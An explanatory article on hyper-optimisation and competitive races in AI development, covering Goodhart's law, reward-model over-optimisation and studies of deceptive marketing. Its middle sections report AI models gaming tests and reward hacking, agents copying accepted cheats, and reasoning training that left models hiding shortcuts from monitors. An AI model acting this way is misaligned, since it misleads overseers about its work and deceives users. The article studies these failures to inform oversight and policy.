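# Hyper-optimisation and runaway competition in AI development: how to judge the risk to society and choose policies against it

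## What hyper-optimisation and runaway competition mean

In AI development, hyper-optimisation means pushing a system towards a measurable target past the point where further gains serve the target's purpose. For example, a company has gone past that point if it trains a chatbot to win users' approval and the chatbot ends up praising bad ideas. Runaway competition means rivalry in which each developer's speed gives the others reason to speed up, so all of them move faster than any would choose. The two often occur together, but a company without rivals can hyper-optimise, and companies can race each other towards a sensible target.

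Neither term has a settled technical definition, and writers use similar terms for different things. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe "unsafe development races", in which two teams compete to build powerful AI and take risks that society would consider irresponsible. Runaway competition is similar, but it is defined by a pace faster than the developers themselves would like, rather than by what society would accept. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) uses "over-competition" for the harmful behaviour of AI agents that debate each other in a contest with one winner. Such terms in a policy document could refer to companies, states or programs, so it helps to check which is meant.

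At the end of 2026, a few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They spend very large sums, and AI does a growing share of the research needed to build new models. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, expected that automating this research could make capabilities grow at an increasing rate. Automation also makes a lead more valuable, because the company with the best model also has the best research tool.

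According to The Korea Times' opinion piece *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk joined calls for "pacing" after agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The article instead blames developers for relentlessly training models for user approval, engagement, completion of simple tasks and test scores, which it says leads to cheating and flattery. If this is right, slowing development without changing these targets would still produce distorted models.

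### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers cannot measure usefulness directly, so they train models on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Time spent in an app, for example, is a common proxy for its usefulness. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, each of which tends to raise the proxy.

Some proxies are wrong from the start, even if nobody optimises hard for them. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a 2019 study of software that picked out patients who might need additional care. The software used patients' recent healthcare costs to measure their risk, but more money was spent on white patients than on Black patients with the same needs. As a result, it gave Black patients the same rating as white patients when the Black patients were considerably sicker, and it identified fewer than half of the Black patients it should have.

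Other proxies work until someone optimises for them. In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every rat tail, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats live. Before the reward, a tail had been decent evidence of a dead rat. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, the AI hit the same three targets over and over, which earned more points than it could have earned by following the course.

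The usual name for this pattern is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hendrycks and colleagues consider that wording too simple and also give a fuller one, in which a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The fuller wording better explains the mechanism. Before anyone tries to raise a proxy, it tracks its purpose in the cases people observe. Pressure creates new cases, and in some of these the easiest way to score highly has nothing to do with the purpose. Moderate pressure usually improves both the score and the outcome it stands for, but the two diverge as pressure increases, at a point that researchers can sometimes locate mathematically. More capable systems find more ways to score highly without serving the purpose, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models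 improve.

### Two chatbot companies

Suppose two companies offer rival chatbots, and both train them to increase the share of users who return the next day. This is a reasonable measure because people go back to things that help them, and it is available within a day, while the quality of advice may take months to show. At first the training improves the product, because users come back to a chatbot that answers quickly and makes fewer mistakes.

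Once those gains run out, the chatbot can still raise the figure by agreeing with whatever the user believes, ending each answer with a question that invites a reply, or presenting itself as a friend. These count towards the target just as a correct answer does, so the product develops towards whatever brings people back.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes the same point about social media. Targets such as return visits measure the user's immediate behaviour and the platform's growth, but leave out long-term cognitive health, the vulnerability of adolescents and the welfare of people who never use the product. The harm to non-users is an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people other than the one who decides. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, for example, the user's family is also harmed, but the return rate doesn't measure that harm.

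Rivalry drives companies to optimise harder, as an example with invented figures shows. Two companies each have half the market, worth 50 to each. If only one trains its AI harder for return visits, it takes 60 and leaves the other 40. The extra training and the complaints it brings cost 2, so that company earns 58. If both train harder, they still split the market evenly and earn 48 each. Training harder therefore pays better whatever the rival does: a company earns 58 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 48 instead of 40 if it doesn't. So both train harder and earn 48, when they could have had 50. Users and their families are also harmed, and neither company's accounts include that harm.

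Economists call this a race to the bottom, in which competition leads all developers to take less care than they would if they decided together. A single owner of both chatbots might keep the same bad target, but it could stop pushing without losing users to a rival. Neither company would push if complaints, lawsuits and lost reputation cost 12 instead of 2, because pushing alone would then bring in 48, less than the 50 from holding back.

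First-mover advantage, the extra market share or learning that a developer gains by releasing before its rivals, puts a company that holds back at a further disadvantage. If it spends three months checking whether its new version flatters people, the other company has three months to form users' habits and collect data on what brings them back. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the general problem that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large.

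OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT resembles the example. The company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It added that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. The New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries examined the effects of such measures in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. According to their article, as reprinted by Khaleej Times, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by April 2025, when OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, its default model.

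OpenAI compared candidate versions of its model by giving them to different groups of users. A version labelled "HH" internally came out ahead because people returned more often, according to The Decoder's account of the same investigation. The team responsible for the model's tone found it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, and warned against releasing it. The company overruled the team because of the return figures, according to the summary on Slashdot. It put a proxy, how often users returned, ahead of the judgement of people who had talked to the model.

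OpenAI later made the chatbot safer, which shows that a company can ease off. This led to "less usage", according to the Times article quoted in varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. When the company set a date in February 2026 for retiring GPT-4o altogether, some users protested that its successor was cold. Fortune (2026) put the old model's daily users at 0.1% of ChatGPT's total, perhaps 100,000 people. A loud protest by so small a group is weak evidence of any large commercial loss.

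"Neither can ease off alone" is thus too strong if it means that a company has no choice on a given day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reports a more careful version from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition constrains the overall outcome even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while. One of the two chatbot companies can hold back this year, but in three years it may have too few users to influence how chatbots behave.

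### Telling harmful competition from the ordinary kind

Most optimisation and most competition do no such damage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that competition between firms lowers the cost of a growing variety of products. If the same two chatbot companies competed on price or on whether their chatbots' code runs, they would push each other towards what their customers want. Competition can also make products safer, provided buyers can tell which products are safer. A hospital that can compare the error rates of two transcription systems will tend to buy the more accurate one, so the developer recovers the money it spent on accuracy.

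Intense rivalry therefore doesn't prove harm, and neither does a company's devotion to a metric. It is better to ask who bears the harm and whether buyers, including people who use a free product, can see it before they choose.

| | Buyers can observe the cost | Buyers cannot observe the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers bear it | A chatbot is slow or expensive, and customers leave. | A chatbot flatters its users, who take the flattery for sound advice. |
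| Other people bear it | A tool makes convincing fake images of strangers, and customers buy it for that reason. | A model has weak safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and neither customers nor victims know. |

Customers can be relied on to correct the problem by going elsewhere only in the top left-hand case. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two industrial disasters that show how the market fails in other cases. Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Buyers ran much of the risk but could not see it in a showroom. At Bhopal in 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people after the company had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. The gas harmed people whether or not they bought pesticide, so better information for customers would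 have done little to protect them.

Ford's president at the time of the Pinto liked to say that "Safety doesn't sell". That is a fair description of the car's fuel tank, but it is much less accurate when the buyer is a hospital that can compare error rates.

The test is harder to apply when the person who chooses a product is not the person who uses it, as when an employer picks a chatbot for its staff. It is also little help with habits, since someone may know that a chatbot keeps them up at night and open it anyway. Politics is a further difficulty, because a voter who believes a false claim may never find out that it is false. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) notes that developers have reason to tune models to win votes as well as sales.

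### Competition in two standard accounts of AI risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is now mainly of historical interest, but its four categories are still useful. It sorts risks by cause into malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs that escape control. The race category covers armies as well as companies, and its defining feature is pressure to deploy unsafe systems even though doing so is in nobody's interest. The paper judged that failure to coordinate and stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. It supported this with reasoning and historical cases, but had no measurements of how much care developers were giving up.

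They discuss the gaming of proxies in a different chapter, under rogue AIs. They connect the two subjects only in a passage on social media, which describes how platforms that refuse addictive formats lose ground to those that use them.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomain "competitive dynamics", under socioeconomic and environmental harm, covers developers or state-like actors that rush to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. This category is wider than runaway competition between companies because it includes states. It also fits the two chatbots poorly, because they may work just as their makers intended. Emotional dependence on a chatbot belongs under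 "overreliance and unsafe use", and proxy gaming under AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, so an official who looked up only "competitive dynamics" would miss much of the harm.

Authors list competitive dynamics as a separate item in 21% of the Repository's documents, and it makes up 1% of the risks they list. The Repository has no ratings of likelihood or severity.

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for such ratings in late 2025, using the same 24 subdomains. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by late 2030 at 16.6% (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if governments and companies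 carried on as before. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, a far lower bar, so the figure is not a forecast of mass death. Saeri and colleagues present it as a summary of expert belief.

With "pragmatic" mitigations, the estimate fell to 7%, a drop of more than half and proportionally steeper than the fall for dangerous capabilities, from 21.5% to 12%. The panel may have thought races were easier to control than the capabilities they produce. But the survey barely defined "pragmatic", so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind. When they picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

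## How to test whether a system is optimised too hard

An expert survey cannot settle whether one particular chatbot has been pushed too far. Its developer can find out by experiment, and so can an outside assessor with enough access. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the true goal in terms that someone could check. For a chatbot that its developer trains on return visits, "helpfulness" is too vague. "Three months later, users still think the advice was sound" would do.
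2. Find a trustworthy measure of that goal and keep it out of training. It can be slow and expensive, because the tester needs it only now and then. Specialists could read a sample of conversations, or researchers could interview users after three months. For a model that writes sales pitches, a fact-checker could count the false claims.
3. Raise the optimisation pressure in steps, and keep a copy of the system from each step.
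4. Take both measurements at every step, and look for the point where the proxy goes on rising but the trustworthy measure stops.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls that point the "hacking threshold". It lists four paths that true quality can take as optimisation pressure rises: it can climb throughout, climb and then fall, fall and then climb, or fall throughout. Measuring quality only before and after training cannot distinguish all four. If a system is well past its best but still better than the untrained version, the comparison would count all of the training as a success.

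Testers also need a way to measure optimisation pressure. The simplest case is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to the same question and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. A tester can increase the pressure by raising N from 10 to 1,000, without retraining anything. For training, researchers usually measure how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

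### Score equals goal plus error

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats the proxy as the sum of the true goal and an error. Some of the error comes from a badly chosen target, such as return visits, but some remains even when the target is right, because developers train on limited data. For example, a vision model can learn to recognise insects by the foliage behind them, then fail when the background is unusual. A good test therefore includes situations unlike the training data.

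Whether selection helps depends on how often the goal and the error take extreme values. Suppose a scoring program adds an independent error to each candidate answer's true quality. Quality and error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best-scoring of 10 candidates then has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true quality of about 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's average score rises to about 4.6 and its average true quality to about 2.3. Quality and error vary equally, so each makes up half of the winning score on average.

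Selection still improves true quality here, although the score overstates it by 1.1 points with 10 candidates and by 2.3 points with 1,000. A growing gap between the proxy and the trustworthy measure is therefore not enough to show hyper-optimisation; true quality must also have stopped rising.

Now suppose one candidate in a hundred triggers a flaw in the scoring that makes its error ten times as variable, in either direction. A group of ten candidates usually includes none of these, but a group of a thousand includes about ten. The one with the largest upward error nearly always wins, with a score of around 15. Almost all of that score is error, so the winner is hardly better than a candidate picked at random.

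The result is even worse if error rises as quality falls. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which the candidates that trigger the flaw are also 3 points worse than the rest.

| Average true quality of the winner | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors normal, variance 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| One candidate in 100 has errors ten times as variable | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
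| Those candidates are also 3 points worse | 1.0 | 0.7 | −2.3 |

The winning score climbs along every row, so a company that watched only the score would see steady progress in all three.

The middle row is a crude version of a heavy tail, in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. When all errors are normally distributed, a candidate with a score of 10 has an expected quality of 5. If instead the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*³, the expected quality of very high scorers falls towards the average as their scores rise. It is about 4 divided by the score, which gives 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100.

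Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model near its starting point. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), Kwa and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a penalty cannot prevent over-optimisation when errors have heavy tails.

### The regimes of Goodhart's law

Maier and his co-authors draw on mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which sort the outcomes into regimes by comparing the tail of the error's distribution with the tail of the goal's.

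- **Benign:** the goal has the heavier tail. Very high scores mostly reflect very high quality, and more optimisation keeps helping.
- **Weak:** the error's tail is heavier than in the benign case. Among the highest scorers, the correlation between score and quality shrinks towards zero, and more optimisation does nothing.
- **Strong:** the error's tail is heavier still. The correlation among the highest scorers turns negative, and more optimisation lowers quality.
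- **Catastrophic:** a strong regime in which expected quality falls without limit.

In the two lower rows of the table, quality falls at least between 100 and 1,000 candidates, which marks the strong regime. The top row is harder to classify because its correlation between score and quality suggests the weak regime, yet the winner's average quality keeps rising. The correlation shrinks towards zero, from 0.71 across all candidates to 0.38 among the top tenth of scorers and 0.25 among the top thousandth. This is partly because the top scorers all have nearly the same score, so a tester should plot average quality against pressure and treat the correlation as a secondary sign.

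Maier and colleagues argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences have many dimensions, and a proxy leaves most of them unconstrained, so the error can grow along any of these. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula or, therefore, calculate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation in principle, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting model size.

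The claim about the default is the weaker half of this argument. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing the shape of the error's tail does not show that it is heavy. The claim about the breaking point is sounder, since the four-step test finds that point only by going past it. For a chatbot that flatters its users, this does little harm, because the developer can go back to an earlier copy. Maier and colleagues are concerned with a capable agent that resists correction once its goals have drifted, which the developer might be unable to undo. The case for setting a limit in advance is therefore much stronger for such agents.

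### What experiments on reward models found

A reward model is a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers fit it to a set of human choices, then use its scores in training instead of asking people each time. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can optimise against such a proxy. Human judgement at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

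*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates a law that the same researchers published in 2023. Under this law, true reward first grows like the square root of the KL divergence, then falls beyond a certain point.

The worked example follows the first half of this law. Choosing the best of 10 candidates corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.4, and choosing the best of 1,000 to about 5.9. Pressure rises about fourfold while true quality doubles, which fits a square-root relationship. But independent normal errors never produce the later fall in true quality, so Gao's result suggests errors with heavier tails, or errors that grow as quality drops.

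*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds that the turning point must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the reward model. A developer therefore cannot assume that a level of pressure that was safe for one reward model is safe for another trained on different data.

Gao used a program in place of humans, which left open whether the pattern would appear with a better measure of truth. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As the number of candidate answers grew, accuracy under ordinary best-of-N selection rose and then fell, but it kept rising under a rule that was more pessimistic about doubtful scores. The decline therefore comes partly from how developers select answers, and a better method can postpone it.

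With some proxies, even light optimisation fails to improve true quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that earned reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scorings, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. A tester who looked only for a peak followed by a fall would have missed the problem, because the true reward never rose.

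Other systems show no decline under the pressure researchers apply. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports separate results for datasets with and without reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. These mixed results are a reason to test each system instead of assuming the outcome.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a version of the test for best-of-N selection that needs fewer resources. The tester ranks a fixed pool of answers by score, compares the ranks with true quality in an audit set, and uses the result to decide whether to limit selection. The audit needs many answers from the top of the ranking. On average, the best of 1,000 candidates is in the top 0.1% by score of all the answers the model might give, so a random audit of 1,000 answers would contain only about one that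 scores as highly as those users would receive.

Rare cheating matters for the same reason. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured how often models pass a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Models from several other developers had rates of 10% or more. If every attempt had a 0.8% chance of cheating, 100 independent attempts would have a 55% chance of including at least one cheat, and a scoring program that selected the best attempt but could not detect cheating would tend to select that one.

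### When a safety measure becomes the target

Measures of safety are proxies too. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts on the reasoning itself.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

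If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model left out of its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by incriminating words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. A model can respond to such training by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Not mentioning them was probably easier, since a shortcut could still earn the task reward.

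In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the training caused the extra shortcuts, which might have increased anyway. Both findings come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. The direction of the change is still a serious warning, because the training made the text that monitors rely on less reliable.

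Anyone who uses a safety measure as a target should also keep a different measure that nobody trains on, and believe an improvement in the target only when the other measure confirms it. In Google's case, the solutions were the check on the reasoning. The same applies to a manager who rewards a team for fewer alarms, or to a regulator when companies learn to pass its compliance test.

According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use what the monitors find to fix weaknesses in its training environments. Thezvi suggests that indirect pressure may be one reason written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

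Such pressure can build up even if a company never trains a model on the measure. If the company trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it has picked the best of twenty on that measure. That is mild pressure compared with the worked example, but the company repeats the choice with every release.

### Where the test fails

Sometimes no trustworthy measure exists. People disagree about what counts as ethical behaviour or good political advice, and Maier and colleagues point out that even one person's preferences are often inconsistent. A tester can partly avoid this problem by measuring a narrower harm that nearly everyone recognises, such as a chatbot endorsing a user's delusion, but the result covers only that harm.

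A measure can also look trustworthy and be worthless. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a program that researchers built to exploit flaws in the scoring of eight well-known tests of AI agents. The program scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. OpenAI had earlier retired SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. Testers can guard against this by first using the measure to score some answers they know are empty or fraudulent. If those answers score well, the measure is no use for checking anything else.

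A sound measure may leak into training. Test questions can end up in the training data, or developers may in effect optimise for the measure by dropping every version that does badly on it. A system that does much better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty has probably been exposed to the old ones. An outside assessor can help by holding the questions and replacing them regularly, though this is expensive when a specialist has to judge each answer.

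Harm that takes years to appear is the hardest to test for. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that a fixed test, unlike people and institutions, does not respond to the system. They imagine radiology departments that adopt an AI diagnostic system. Junior doctors learn from its annotations, senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise, and the AI learns from doctors who confirm its suggestions. The system could keep scoring well on a fixed set of old scans while the doctors became less able to catch its mistakes.

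The example is hypothetical, but it shows a real limitation of the procedure, which compares versions of a system while assuming that the people around it don't change. The procedure can also miss problems that arise when several systems interact. Trivedi and colleagues cite 2020 research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each algorithm did well on its own target, so testing one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

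A developer can narrow the gap by keeping a random group of users on an older version, or without the product, for a year or more and comparing them with everyone else. This would pick up a slow loss of skill or a growing dependence on the chatbot. The developer loses some business, though, and the model under study may be out of date before the results arrive. The comparison also misses harm that reaches both groups equally, as when a chatbot's false claims spread to people who have never used it.

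## What optimising for market success does to products and people

Training a model to be popular can make it less honest, though most of the evidence comes from simulations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained models to win over shoppers choosing between two sales pitches, voters choosing between two campaign statements, and social media users choosing which of two posts to like.

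El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters who each picked a favourite and explained why. They then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches it to imitate the message that most characters preferred and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting the characters' comments, which could help the model learn which parts of a message worked. They instructed the model throughout to stay faithful to its source.

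Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per market. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement. After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of contests in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5% respectively. GPT-4o checked the messages written before and after this training for five problems.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen | Llama |
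|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch cover as soft silicone, although the product description did not specify a material.

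Most of the paper's headline figures combine results from different trained models, which makes the trade-off look tidier than it was. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported with it comes from Llama after text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised deception by only 5.7%. The election figures, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. Only the social media figures, 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single trained model.

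Most of the rises are also small in absolute terms. Llama's 14.0% rise means about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. The number of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Deception cannot explain most of the extra sales either. Even if every misleading pitch had beaten its rival, those 2.6% of pitches could have added at most 1.3 points to Llama's 5.9-point advantage. If GPT-4o flagged most of the misleading pitches, a seller could discard them and keep nearly all of the advantage, so a seller would lose far fewer sales by being honest than the paper's title implies.

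The experiment also tests hyper-optimisation more than rivalry. During training, each message competed only with another message from the same model, and a monopolist with the same data would have ended up with the same product. Competition matters because it gives companies a reason to do this training. One run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, which any online seller could afford, so rules that cover only frontier developers would miss many of those who do such training.

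### From simulated audiences to real ones

Some of the 20 characters came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more contests, but the harms were less consistent. Misleading sales claims rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Across both models and both training methods, 7 of the 20 rates of harm fell, compared with 2 of 20 for the first audience.

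The two experiments also give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Untrained Qwen's instructions did not mention the audience, yet it added figures to 1.7% of its social media posts in one experiment and 2.7% in the other. The paper's error margins don't include this variation because they come from repeating only the automated check, not the training.

The automated judge is another weak point because it counted any number missing from the source as disinformation. It would therefore flag a correct figure from the model's training and miss a false statement without numbers. Human checkers mostly agreed with the judge's labels, but this shows only that the judge applied its definition fairly well.

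The best evidence that the results carry over to people is a test in which 38 participants made 925 choices between product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. But they spent no money, had to choose one of the two descriptions, and had no chance to discover a false claim, return the product or leave a bad review. *Moloch's Bargain* notes that real users might penalise fabrication.

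The simulated shoppers also had to buy something. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated users with real purchases, and its title describes this problem. A real shopper who distrusts both pitches can close the page, and training that never includes this choice doesn't penalise the model for putting people off.

Simulated people can still predict ordinary answers well. El and Zou cite 2024 research by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated with the real results at 0.85. But Hullman and Broska (2026) find little consensus on how to validate such stand-ins for studying human behaviour. Training a model against simulated people is also a harder test of them than prediction, because the model will tend to find the messages on which they differ from real people.

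*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by AI bargaining agents, some of them fine-tuned, but its markets were also simulated. So there is fairly good evidence that training on simulated customers makes sales pitches more appealing to people, but weaker evidence that it makes the pitches less honest.

### Content that chases a ranking

Website owners increasingly rewrite pages so that AI search tools will show them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when many of them do this repeatedly. In each of 20 rounds, an AI model ranked between five and ten documents for each of 120 queries, in six fields such as retail and news. A statistical program identified the features that distinguished the top tenth, and a second model rewrote just under 30% of the other documents to resemble them. A third model scored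 the quality of the documents.

After the rewriting, resemblance to the winners predicted quality less well in all six fields. The correlation fell by 0.07 on average, and in news it fell from 0.16 to 0.06. When the researchers aimed the rewriting at randomly chosen features instead, the correlation fell less in news and rose slightly in retail and debate. This suggests that the pursuit of rank, rather than the rewriting itself, caused most of the decline.

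The documents hardly got worse, and in retail their quality rose. But the ranking became less useful to readers trying to find the better documents. Publishers also spent resources on rounds of rewriting that mostly cancelled each other out, much as the two chatbot companies trained harder and still split the market evenly.

The correlations were weak to begin with, so readers lost only a weak signal. The simulation also kept the ranking model fixed, whereas a real search company can change its ranking when publishers learn to exploit it. *CHASE* does not estimate how often such changes would be enough to counter the exploitation.

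### Agents that copy what gets accepted

A bad practice can also spread when others see it succeed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents from six models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to use tricks to pass it and to report any task they could not complete.

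When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures come from teams that produced their own cheats, so the groups may also have faced different problems. The experiments in which Vaid controlled the record are better evidence of cause. With no cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated, and adding a single accepted cheat raised that share to 96%. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated without the accepted cheat and 86% with it, while for GPT-5.6-terra the shares were 17% and 58%. Luna's high starting rate is probably due to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence alone, 30 of 68 single agents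 cheated.

Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that the system had not labelled, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. A company that uses teams of agents should therefore run hidden tests before it marks any work as accepted.

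The effect varies widely between models and tasks, and fourteen of the experiments used only GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Seeing a cheat also made agents more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but this effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

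Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would arise in practice. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents in one real incident shared exploits on a message board, but they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Character.AI

The most serious claims about products built to hold attention concern companion chatbots. Character.AI lets people create and talk to characters, including imitations of celebrities and fictional figures. According to a court filing by US states, described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), it has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026)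 puts the number of monthly users above 20 million.

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had felt he was in love with one of the chatbots, and that the company neither offered help nor told a parent when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families sued too. In a separate complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General accuses the product of psychological manipulation and of encouraging suicide, and a plaintiff who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) called such products addictive.

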